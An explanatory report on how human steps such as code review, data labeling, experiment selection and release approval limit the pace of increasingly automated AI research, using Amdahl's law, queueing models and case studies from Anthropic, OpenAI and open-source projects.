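# Human approvals, evaluations and data labeling as limits on the speed of automated AI research

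## When a human step sets the pace of research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. At the companies that build the most advanced systems, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, such as writing and running code) now do a large part. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, its developer, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agents in the research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor by mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

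People still decide which projects get computing power, review code, label data, grade results, study how users respond and approve releases. Some of these steps take an hour and others take weeks, and faster coding by AI agents doesn't by itself shorten any of them. Once research labor is cheap and fast, these human steps might set the pace of AI progress. Companies might instead automate them, apply them to only a sample of the work, run them alongside other work, or drop them.

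### One cycle of research

AI research is mostly a loop in which each result shapes the next experiment. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research group Epoch AI to list all the tasks involved, sorts more than sixty of them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task but a person still supervises, corrects and approves the output, so even a highly automated task can be delayed until someone is available. A slightly different division is more useful for tracking these delays: choose, build, run, analyze, decide and release.

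The cycle starts when someone chooses an idea and gives it compute, meaning time on the company's chips. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. Similarly, in ordinary programming, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

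The next step is building the code and datasets. A reviewer may have to read each code change before it goes in. If the dataset consists of human judgments, such as preference data (records of which of two model answers is better), people have to supply them. Running the experiment takes mostly machine time, though *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also need to watch large training runs, using rules of thumb and intervening during the run.

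Analysis can be instant when an automatic test scores the result. Otherwise, experts grade the work by hand, or the company tests the model with users and waits for their reactions. Someone then decides whether to scale the idea up, repeat the experiment or abandon it, and the cycle starts again. Occasionally a cycle ends in a public release, which follows a safety review.

Any of these human steps is a serial gate if it must finish before the next step of the project can start. A research gate delays further research, while a release gate delays only the public release, so the company can keep experimenting with the model in the meantime.

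A human step delays a project only if it is on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which determines how long the project takes. Suppose a project needs both a five-day labeling job and a seven-day training run, and the two start at the same time. Faster labeling would not shorten the project. If the training run drops to three days, the labeling job becomes the binding limit, the step that sets the overall pace, even though the labelers work at the same speed as before.

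Implementing ideas in AI research now takes much less human time, so waits for human approval can matter more. In 2024, AI researchers told Epoch AI that forming hypotheses was fast but implementing them was time-consuming. A day's wait for a colleague's approval adds little to a project that needs weeks of programming. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that doing the work, as opposed to choosing and judging it, took almost no human time, although it still used compute.

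### Amdahl's law

A rule from parallel computing gives the size of the effect. Amdahl's law caps the overall speedup of a process by the share of it that does not speed up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speedup, p is the fraction of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. The rest of the work, which takes the same time as before, accounts for the fraction 1 − p. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches its upper bound, 1/(1 − p).

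An illustrative research cycle lasts 10 days, with 4 days of labor, 4 days of running experiments and 2 days of human gates, one after another. Labor is therefore 40% of the cycle (p = 0.4). If agents make the labor 30 times faster (s = 30), the whole cycle becomes 1.63 times faster (S = 1.63).

| Version of the cycle | Labor (days) | Experiments (days) | Human gates (days) | Total (days) | Gates' share |
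|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Labor 30 times faster | 0.13 | 4 | 2 | 6.13 | 33% |
| Labor 30 times faster, no gates | 0.13 | 4 | 0 | 4.13 | 0% |
| Labor 30 times faster, experiments cut to 1 day | 0.13 | 1 | 2 | 3.13 | 64% |

Making labor thirty times faster makes the whole cycle only 1.63 times faster, and infinitely fast labor would raise that to just 1.67. The gates' share of the cycle rises from 20% to 33%, even though no one reviews more slowly. Experiments still take twice as long as the gates, so a company trying to speed up research at this stage would improve its computing first. Once experiments also shrink to one day, the gates take up 64% of the cycle. Removing the two days of gates therefore helps more as the other steps get faster. It would make the original cycle 1.25 times faster, the cycle with fast labor 1.48 times faster, and the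 cycle with both fast labor and fast experiments 2.76 times faster.

How much experiments can be shortened is in dispute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that they have serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Trammell compares this to engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. If AI experiments are like that, machine time could continue to set the pace of research for a long while, and human steps would matter less than the last row of the table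 suggests.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same logic to the algorithms themselves. They imagine a training method whose total compute is the sum of what two necessary components use, where AI helps to improve only one. Progress speeds up while that component comes to need less compute, then stalls because of the other, unless AI starts to help improve that one too.

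Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, but people change the mix. If coding takes less time, they may do more of it or spend the saved hours on whatever is now scarce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, tested the fixed-mix assumption against Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then even if coding came to take no time at all, they could only double their other work. If research also needs code and other work in strict proportion, the amount of useful code could only double too. An eightfold rise would be impossible under these assumptions, so Kwa rejects the strict version of the bottleneck.

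The inference is reasonable, but it rests on lines of code. Kwa concedes that AI may write longer code for the same function, and that people take on projects barely worth doing when code is easy to produce. An eightfold increase in code could also mean a much smaller gain in research.

### Latency, throughput and queues

The worked cycle assumes that the gates take a fixed two days. Real gates slow down when more work arrives, and describing this requires two measures: latency, the time one item takes to pass through a step, and throughput, the number of items that pass through per unit of time. Throughput can change while latency stays the same. For example, a week-long user study has a latency of a week whether it covers one model version or fifty.

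Chan and colleagues observe that, in a given period, automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a general imbalance in which the supply of agent labor grows with compute while the supply of human oversight is bounded.

Consider a reviewer who can clear 10 items a day, so that a single review takes a tenth of a day on average. Items arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. The simplest standard model of such a line, which queueing theorists label M/M/1 (random arrivals, random service times, one server), gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review:

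average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 8 arrivals a day, the average delay is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. At 9.5 arrivals, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or 2 days. The delay quadruples when arrivals rise by less than a fifth, even though the reviewer still has spare time. This happens because items arrive in random clumps, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has few idle hours to work off a clump. At 12 arrivals a day, the delay has no stable average because the backlog grows by about two items a day for as long as the mismatch lasts. After 50 working days, about a hundred items are waiting.

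In the worked cycle, if half a day of the two gate days is a review of this kind at 8 arrivals a day, and faster labor raises arrivals to 9.5, the longer queue stretches the review to 2 days. The cycle then lengthens from 6.13 days to 7.63, and the overall speedup falls from 1.63 to 1.31.

Latency also matters when AI improves the research that produces the next AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this loop with two main quantities, a reproduction number R and a delay τ (tau). R compares the boost an improvement gives to later research with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and improvements compound if it is above 1. τ is the time between an improvement and its return as greater research capability in a successor system. Burtsev shows that as research throughput rises, the growth rate of the compounding effect approaches a ceiling of ln(R)/τ,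 where ln is the natural logarithm. This means an improvement can multiply by R at most once per delay.

If R is 2 and the delay τ is six months, the value Burtsev uses for illustration, the effect doubles no faster than every six months, however many experiments the laboratory runs. If human steps account for two of those months, removing them allows a doubling every four. Nobody has measured R, and Burtsev treats the model's numbers as scenarios. But the model's structure shows why a laboratory with enormous throughput might still care about a few weeks of waiting for approval. Burtsev also notes that people can keep a substantial part in the process if they evaluate and integrate AI-generated work efficiently.

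### How a gate stops binding

An organization that finds itself waiting at a gate has five main ways out, and they act on latency and throughput differently.

- More reviewers. This raises throughput. It lowers latency only by shortening the line, never below the time that one review takes. With a second, equally fast reviewer and a shared line, 12 arrivals a day no longer cause a growing backlog, and an item takes about 0.16 days on average, against 0.1 for the review alone.
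- Sampling. The reviewer checks some items and lets the rest through. If one item in three of those 12 gets a check, the reviewer sees 4 a day and each takes about 0.17 days. The other 8 have no latency at all, and no check. Sampling suits code changes or labels, which come in thousands. It does little for a decision that comes up twice a year, such as whether to release a model.
- Overlap with other work. The gate keeps its latency and its throughput but leaves the critical path, because the project goes ahead provisionally while the reviewer works. If the gates in the worked cycle ran entirely alongside the experiments, the cycle with fast labor would take 4.13 days, the same as with no gates. With one-day experiments it would take 2.13, since one day of gates would stick out. The price is wasted work whenever the reviewer says no.
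- An AI substitute. A model that does the checking can improve both measures, since it answers quickly and a company can run many copies. Where people still handle part of the load, their items keep a human's latency and the gain is mostly in throughput.
- Removal. The latency falls to zero, throughput at that point has no limit, and whatever the gate used to catch now gets through.

Substituting AI for the human is the most contested of these. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking of AI outputs at Google DeepMind and found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. That favors a partial substitute over a complete one, at least for that task. They also found that human raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. *Some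 Simple Economics of AGI* raises the concern that if the model checking the work tends to fail in the same places as the model that did it, the share of work that appears verified can hold steady while quality drops. The check would then no longer limit the pace of research, partly because it was missing errors.

Some delays are hard to shorten. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives user interviews and regulatory approval as examples of delays that an agent cannot shorten by thinking faster. Adding interviewers allows more users to be interviewed in the same week, but learning how people feel about a product after a month of use still takes a month. Researchers can wait, work on something else in the meantime, or go without the answer.

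### Two opposed claims

One claim is that as agents take over the rest of the research cycle, the remaining human steps will fill more and more of it, until AI progresses at roughly the speed at which people can choose, check and approve. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Anthropic describes several possible futures and thinks its own evidence points to one in which people still set directions and judge results while AI does most of the development. It adds that the bottleneck has already moved once, to human code review.

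Liang gives the most explicit theoretical version of this claim. In the model, a task is a long series of decisions, some fraction of which are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Each novel decision needs human input, and people must also check a constant fraction of the output, so human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to task size unless the agent can handle the task entirely. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions, and names the developments that would undo it. Automatic tests or formal proofs could replace human checking, and an agent that learned a person's intentions while it worked would need less and less instruction. The result therefore depends on some need for human judgment persisting, which the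 model cannot establish.

The opposing view is that when a human step seriously delays a laboratory, the laboratory will automate it, apply it to only a sample of cases, run it in parallel with other work or abolish it, until compute sets the pace of research. Anthropic also describes a future in which AI systems build their successors and progress depends on the availability of compute or the speed of finding efficiencies. It suggests that research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust, may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. Takeoff scenarios such as *AI 2027* depend on something like this when they project that research will become many times faster.

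Economic theory does not settle whether human steps will set the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor as a possible bottleneck if agents can help with only some parts of research. In a note on that paper published by METR (2026), two of its coauthors say that the evidence for the bottlenecks they considered, including data, compute and experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

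A human step can limit the pace of research for two reasons. AI may be unable to do the step well enough, in which case better models will eventually remove the limit. Or AI may be able to do it, but a law, a company policy or slow adoption keeps a person there. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish work that AI could automate from work that companies have automated. Forecasts of AI capabilities can help predict when the first kind of limit will end, but they are of little use for the second.

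Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers divide their time, survey how much AI is involved in high-stakes decisions such as starting a training run, and keep lists of the actions that agents may take with and without human approval. If updated regularly, these lists would show when a company stopped requiring human approval for an action. Without such records, the best evidence is what companies did when a particular human step began to slow them down.

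## Code review at Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

A second programmer usually reads a change to shared software before it takes effect. The author submits the change as a pull request, the reviewer asks for corrections or approves it, and the author merges it into the shared codebase. An experiment that needs the new code has to wait for this review. When people write the code themselves, reviewers can generally keep up. At Anthropic, reviewers began to fall behind as Claude wrote more of the code. The company's account is the clearest documented case of a human step becoming the bottleneck.

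### How much more code

Anthropic's engineers merged about the same number of lines per person per day from 2021 through 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company stated in its amended stock-market prospectus that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Claude's share of the code grew from over 80% in May to over 90% in September.

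The figures that jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter both describe daily code per engineer relative to 2024, but they may not be directly comparable. The first counts merged lines and divides them among everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. The second is the "volume" of code contributed per engineer, which could be a different count over a smaller group.

The two shares are less comparable. The May figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no person wrote. The September figure is a share of "code contributions". Before then, Anthropic's leaders had estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, so part of the rise from 80% to 90% may come from counting differently.

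Earlier claims varied for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that in late 2025 AI wrote closer to 50% than 90% of merged lines, though its share was probably closer to 90% counting every script that was useful once. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

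Other counts suggest that the acceleration in mid-2026 was real. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, reports that daily merges at an AI lab passed 30,000 by September, and that its engineers had to replace Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in five months. The lab is very likely Anthropic, which describes moving to an in-house version control system in five months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* also reports a 25-fold increase in the company's automated test jobs over six months. Neither figure measures lines per engineer, and hiring adds to both, but a twelvefold rise in merges is hard to explain by a change of definition.

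### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Wordier code and marginal projects both inflate it. A note from METR (2026) makes a similar point about time savings. Even if AI makes a set of tasks ten times faster, people probably don't create ten times as much value, because the set includes nice-to-have tools they would not have built without AI.

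Some of the extra work is useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic says the work would not have been done otherwise, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of work it would have chosen to pay for.

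Kwa, who used the eightfold figure to reject a strict bottleneck, also used it to estimate how much more a single researcher now accomplishes. The estimate treats research output Y as a combination of code C and other work N, such as thinking, writing and communicating:

Y = C^a × N^(1−a)

The exponent a is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

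Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function, and it assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. They measure substitution with an elasticity, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, researchers need code and other work in strict proportion, the case Kwa rejects. At σ = 1 the formula above holds, and at higher values extra code more easily makes up for a lack of other work. Suppose researchers divide their time in whatever way yields the most research. Two equations then connect the rise in code M, the speedup per hour of coding s and the researcher's overall uplift U:

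M = s^σ × U^(1−σ)

U = (½ s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

The halves are the original shares of time. (At σ = 1 the second equation becomes U = √s.) Solving for M = 8 gives these values:

| Substitution (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The uplift hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers end up coding for only a sixth of their time and spend the freed hours on other work, so an eightfold rise in code requires a 23-fold speedup. If code is a good substitute, they end up coding for most of their time, and a fivefold speedup is enough.

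The estimate depends much more on the value of a line of code. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. Their code was an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as long with AI. At the central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise in code written without AI, and the uplift falls to about 2.1. Kwa also models the possibility that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and settles on an uplift of roughly 2.5. That figure is for an individual researcher; the company's overall pace also depends on compute.

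Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Readers of the published version also disagreed about how much longer AI code is. One guessed that AI uses 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, or up to twice as many if the count includes superfluous tests and instruction files. Another found anything from 1.25 to 2.5 times plausible. One suggested test was to have AI delete every useless line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much each shrinks.

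Others doubted that researchers divide their time so well. One commenter thought most of the new code was product code, barely useful for research, and that engineers have some incentive to write more of it because code is such a visible measure. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code. Another commenter, who builds software with agents, said they were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

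The third-quarter figure strengthens these objections. Replacing 8 with 45 in the simple formula gives an uplift of 6.7, more than double the previous quarter's value. In March, when code per person was nearly 6 times its old level, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as without AI, and the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. An uplift of 6.7 by September is possible, but it is more plausible that the average line of code became less valuable as code became easier to produce.

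### An automated reviewer

Reviewers have to read every line, whether or not it is valuable. Suppose engineers in 2024 spent a tenth of their time on review. Reading 8 times as much code with the same care would take 80% of their time, and reading 45 times as much would take four and a half times their working week. Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck but did not give waiting times or the size of the backlog, so outsiders cannot tell how much research was delayed.

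By then Anthropic already had an automated reviewer, a version of Claude that checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

This is a good result in one respect, because very capable engineers had missed those bugs. But the sample contained only bugs that got past human checks, so the test measures what the AI reviewer adds to those checks, not how well it would replace them. Human reviewers may catch many bugs that Claude would miss. Anthropic also didn't report a false alarm rate, and each false alarm takes some of an engineer's time.

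The sample is also limited as evidence about research. An incident on a chat service is visible, whereas a mistake in research code may give an experiment the wrong result without crashing anything or being noticed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the concern that a checker will fail in the same places as the author. This concern applies more strongly to new code than to the code in the test, because human engineers made the old mistakes and Claude now writes most of the code that it reviews.

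Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that once automated reviews were thorough and covered most changes, the team that builds Claude Code began to look for the minimum human review time that would not increase incidents or reverts (merged changes that someone has to undo). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automated verification and AI review, with human approval depending on the risk of the change.

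The AI layers work quickly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Fifty rounds would take more than seven weeks with a human reviewer who answered once a day. Some of the AI layers' effort may be wasted, however, since InfoQ also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

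Reverts and incidents are reasonable measures for a product like Claude Code, whose users notice when something breaks. But they reveal flaws late and miss those that nobody discovers. Even if the number of incidents per change stays constant, a twelvefold rise in changes will produce twelve times as many incidents.

In November, Anthropic released a test version of a service that removes the human from some approvals. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that the service's agents can review, fix and approve a change, and that Anthropic warns customers the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

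Meanwhile, the machines that test and store the code came under strain. Test jobs on Anthropic's continuous integration (CI) system, which runs automated tests on code changes, increased 25-fold. The service that selects which tests to run needed three patches before engineers found a lasting solution. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* advises managers to track how long pull requests take, partly because build and test systems may struggle to keep up.

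### Human review in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses public records from open-source projects, which show who reviewed each change and what they wrote, to measure how human review has changed. The sample covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The paper compares the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

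They used two measures. The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. The comment rate is the number of comments that people left on specific lines, per thousand lines changed, in pull requests that a person reviewed. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request so that a few talkative reviewers would not distort the results.

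By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. Even so, the review rate for changes with no detected AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally.

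The comment rate fell much further. By June 2026 it was 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and 36% for changes with it. Multiplying the growth in code by the 46% figure (2.83 × 0.46) suggests that reviewers wrote about 1.3 times as many comments per contributor, on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with a pooled average, but it is about what one would expect if reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention to give.

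Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 accounts separately because these accounts used automation to submit pull requests in bulk. Each had 300 or more merged in at least one quarter. The review rate for these accounts fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among repositories that were active throughout, it fell to a median of 40%. People left line comments on only 3% to 7% of these accounts' pull requests.

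Comments per line can fall even when reviewers pay as much attention as before. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a reviewer who comments on each function as often as before will leave 45% fewer comments per line. That would account for much of the decline in comments per line on changes written entirely by AI. AI tools may also fix small mistakes that reviewers used to point out. But a stable review rate is weak evidence of careful reading, because a quick glance before approval counts as a review just as a close reading does.

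### Faster review and less human reading

Anthropic sped up code review by using Claude, which can check changes much faster than a colleague could. But human attention per line must have fallen sharply. Even if engineers who once spent a tenth of their time on review now spent all of it, 45 times as much code would get less than a quarter of the former attention per line. Reading 30,000 merges a day at ten minutes each would occupy 625 people full-time.

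The best evidence that human review stopped limiting the pace is the growth in code per engineer. If the two series are comparable, it rose more than fivefold in the quarter after Anthropic had reported the bottleneck, which could not have happened if people had still been reading every change at their old speed. AI took over most of the checking, and people kept reviewing the changes that seemed riskiest. Human review therefore limited the pace of research for months at most, although nobody has shown how many more mistakes now get through.

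Code review is meant to teach a second person how the system works, as well as to catch bugs. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change. They propose comprehension audits, in which researchers would have to explain their work to independent examiners.

The Claude Code team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ. This is not new for a large program, but in the past someone had understood each part while writing it. One member of the team told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that rewriting a whole program, long considered a terrible idea, is now fine if it has good tests. Good tests can show that a rewritten program still behaves as before, but they are less help to a researcher deciding whether the code measures the right thing.

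Some researchers describe losing track of their own work. An Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who reports barely looking at raw code. They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging when they were learning a new programming library. If the same happens to engineers at AI companies, the people who approve the riskiest changes will gradually become worse at judging them.

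## Choosing experiments and allocating compute at OpenAI and Anthropic

Once the code for an experiment is ready, running it still takes chips, and AI companies can't run everything their researchers think of. Much of the research at OpenAI aims to improve one of its core models. Researchers design the change, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. Larger tests need more chips, so fewer ideas can go on to them.

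OpenAI reports that people judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It doesn't say which people, or how often they meet. The choices vary widely in size. A researcher who already has some chips may pick the next small experiment in minutes, while a test that would use much of the company's compute has to compete with other teams' plans.

Epoch AI puts all of these choices in "decide", the first of the six phases in its list of research tasks. It modeled the list on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but wrote its own because O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too vague for tracking automation. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe (a method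 for refining a model after its initial training).

### Cheap ideas and scarce chips

Agents make ideas easier to produce and try out, but they don't supply more chips. Anthropic describes a surge of new ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations among its staff, far more than it has the capacity to pursue. Suppose a company has enough chips for 20 large tests a quarter. If agents help its researchers propose 400 tests instead of 40, the company can run one in twenty rather than half, and someone has ten times as many proposals to read.

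A code reviewer has to work through the whole backlog eventually, because engineers want every change merged. Whoever allocates chips can reject most of theirs. What the company gains from the longer list therefore depends on how well it chooses. If the true values of the ideas and the chooser's estimates of them both follow bell curves, a standard result in statistics gives the gain:

average value of the chosen ideas = r × i

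Value is measured in standard deviations above the average idea. The accuracy r is the correlation between the chooser's estimates and the true values. The factor i depends only on the share of proposals that get chips. It is about 0.80 when half of them do and 2.06 when one in twenty does.

| Accuracy of the chooser (r) | Best 20 of 40 | Best 20 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.03 |
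| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.55 |

A hasty choice from the long list (0.52) is better than a more careful choice from the short one (0.40), so a company might reasonably scrutinize ideas less carefully. But accuracy also matters more with the long list, where raising r from 0.25 to 0.50 adds about 0.5, compared with 0.20 for the short list. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good on average as the original 40, which is optimistic if people now propose ideas they would once have dismissed.

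*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) similarly calls research taste a multiplier on compute. A model with good taste learns more from the same chips because it picks the right experiment.

### What agents decide now

OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to classify the text and code that its research agents produced. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, with technical help and the monitoring of training runs increasing notably, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

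That fraction is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it. Deciding to give one idea a thousand chips takes a sentence, while the code to test it may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's explicit statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, and the company repeats it in *The work now within reach*.

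People also steer the work after they have chosen it. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents might have succeeded without some of these interventions, but the figure suggests that many agents still depend on someone being available during tasks of this length. More researchers now run four or more agents at once and must divide their attention among them.

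Other waits for human help have shrunk at OpenAI. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. But the agents also use computing power. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

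Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 to estimate how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the estimate depends partly on their judgment.

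At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the work under close direction and a person makes the decisions. At level 4, "leads", a person still approves the output. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the shift from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Epoch AI's definition of "leads" doesn't require AI to make such decisions, since Claude can lead a task that a person chose.

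The 26% is therefore compatible with people making every important allocation decision at Anthropic. It does imply that they direct less of the work as it happens and approve more of it at the end, so a busy supervisor is now more likely to delay a finished result than work in progress.

According to Soni, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic considers these published figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The figures don't show who made the many decisions behind this allocation.

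### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested Claude on the small day-to-day choices researchers make. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher went off course for a while. It then showed various Claude models only what had happened before that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

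Anthropic compared its models' suggestions with the researcher's own choice at 129 moments when that choice had room for improvement. The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic stresses that this isn't a fair contest, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 other moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran this second comparison to check the judge for bias, and the low figure is reassuring because a judge that simply favored Claude would have preferred its suggestions in both sets.

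The two results also give a rough idea of when it would pay to let the model choose every time. If a share q of all moments are detours, and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, its suggestion is better in this share of cases:

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This is above one half only if q is greater than 68%, so the model would win most of the time only if researchers went wrong at more than about two out of three decisions. The calculation counts all wins equally, though, and avoiding a detour that wastes a day may outweigh several slightly worse choices elsewhere. A model that could recognize detours in advance would be very useful, but Anthropic identified these moments with hindsight.

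Agents have done better when they controlled a whole project with a clear measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

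### Experimental taste against experts

It is hard to tell from a project like this whether the agents chose good experiments or just coded and ran them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated these two skills. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code and can't run any, so a model gets no advantage from being a better programmer.

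The test has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models can't learn the answers. In an example they published but didn't use, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, within 120 hours of real time.

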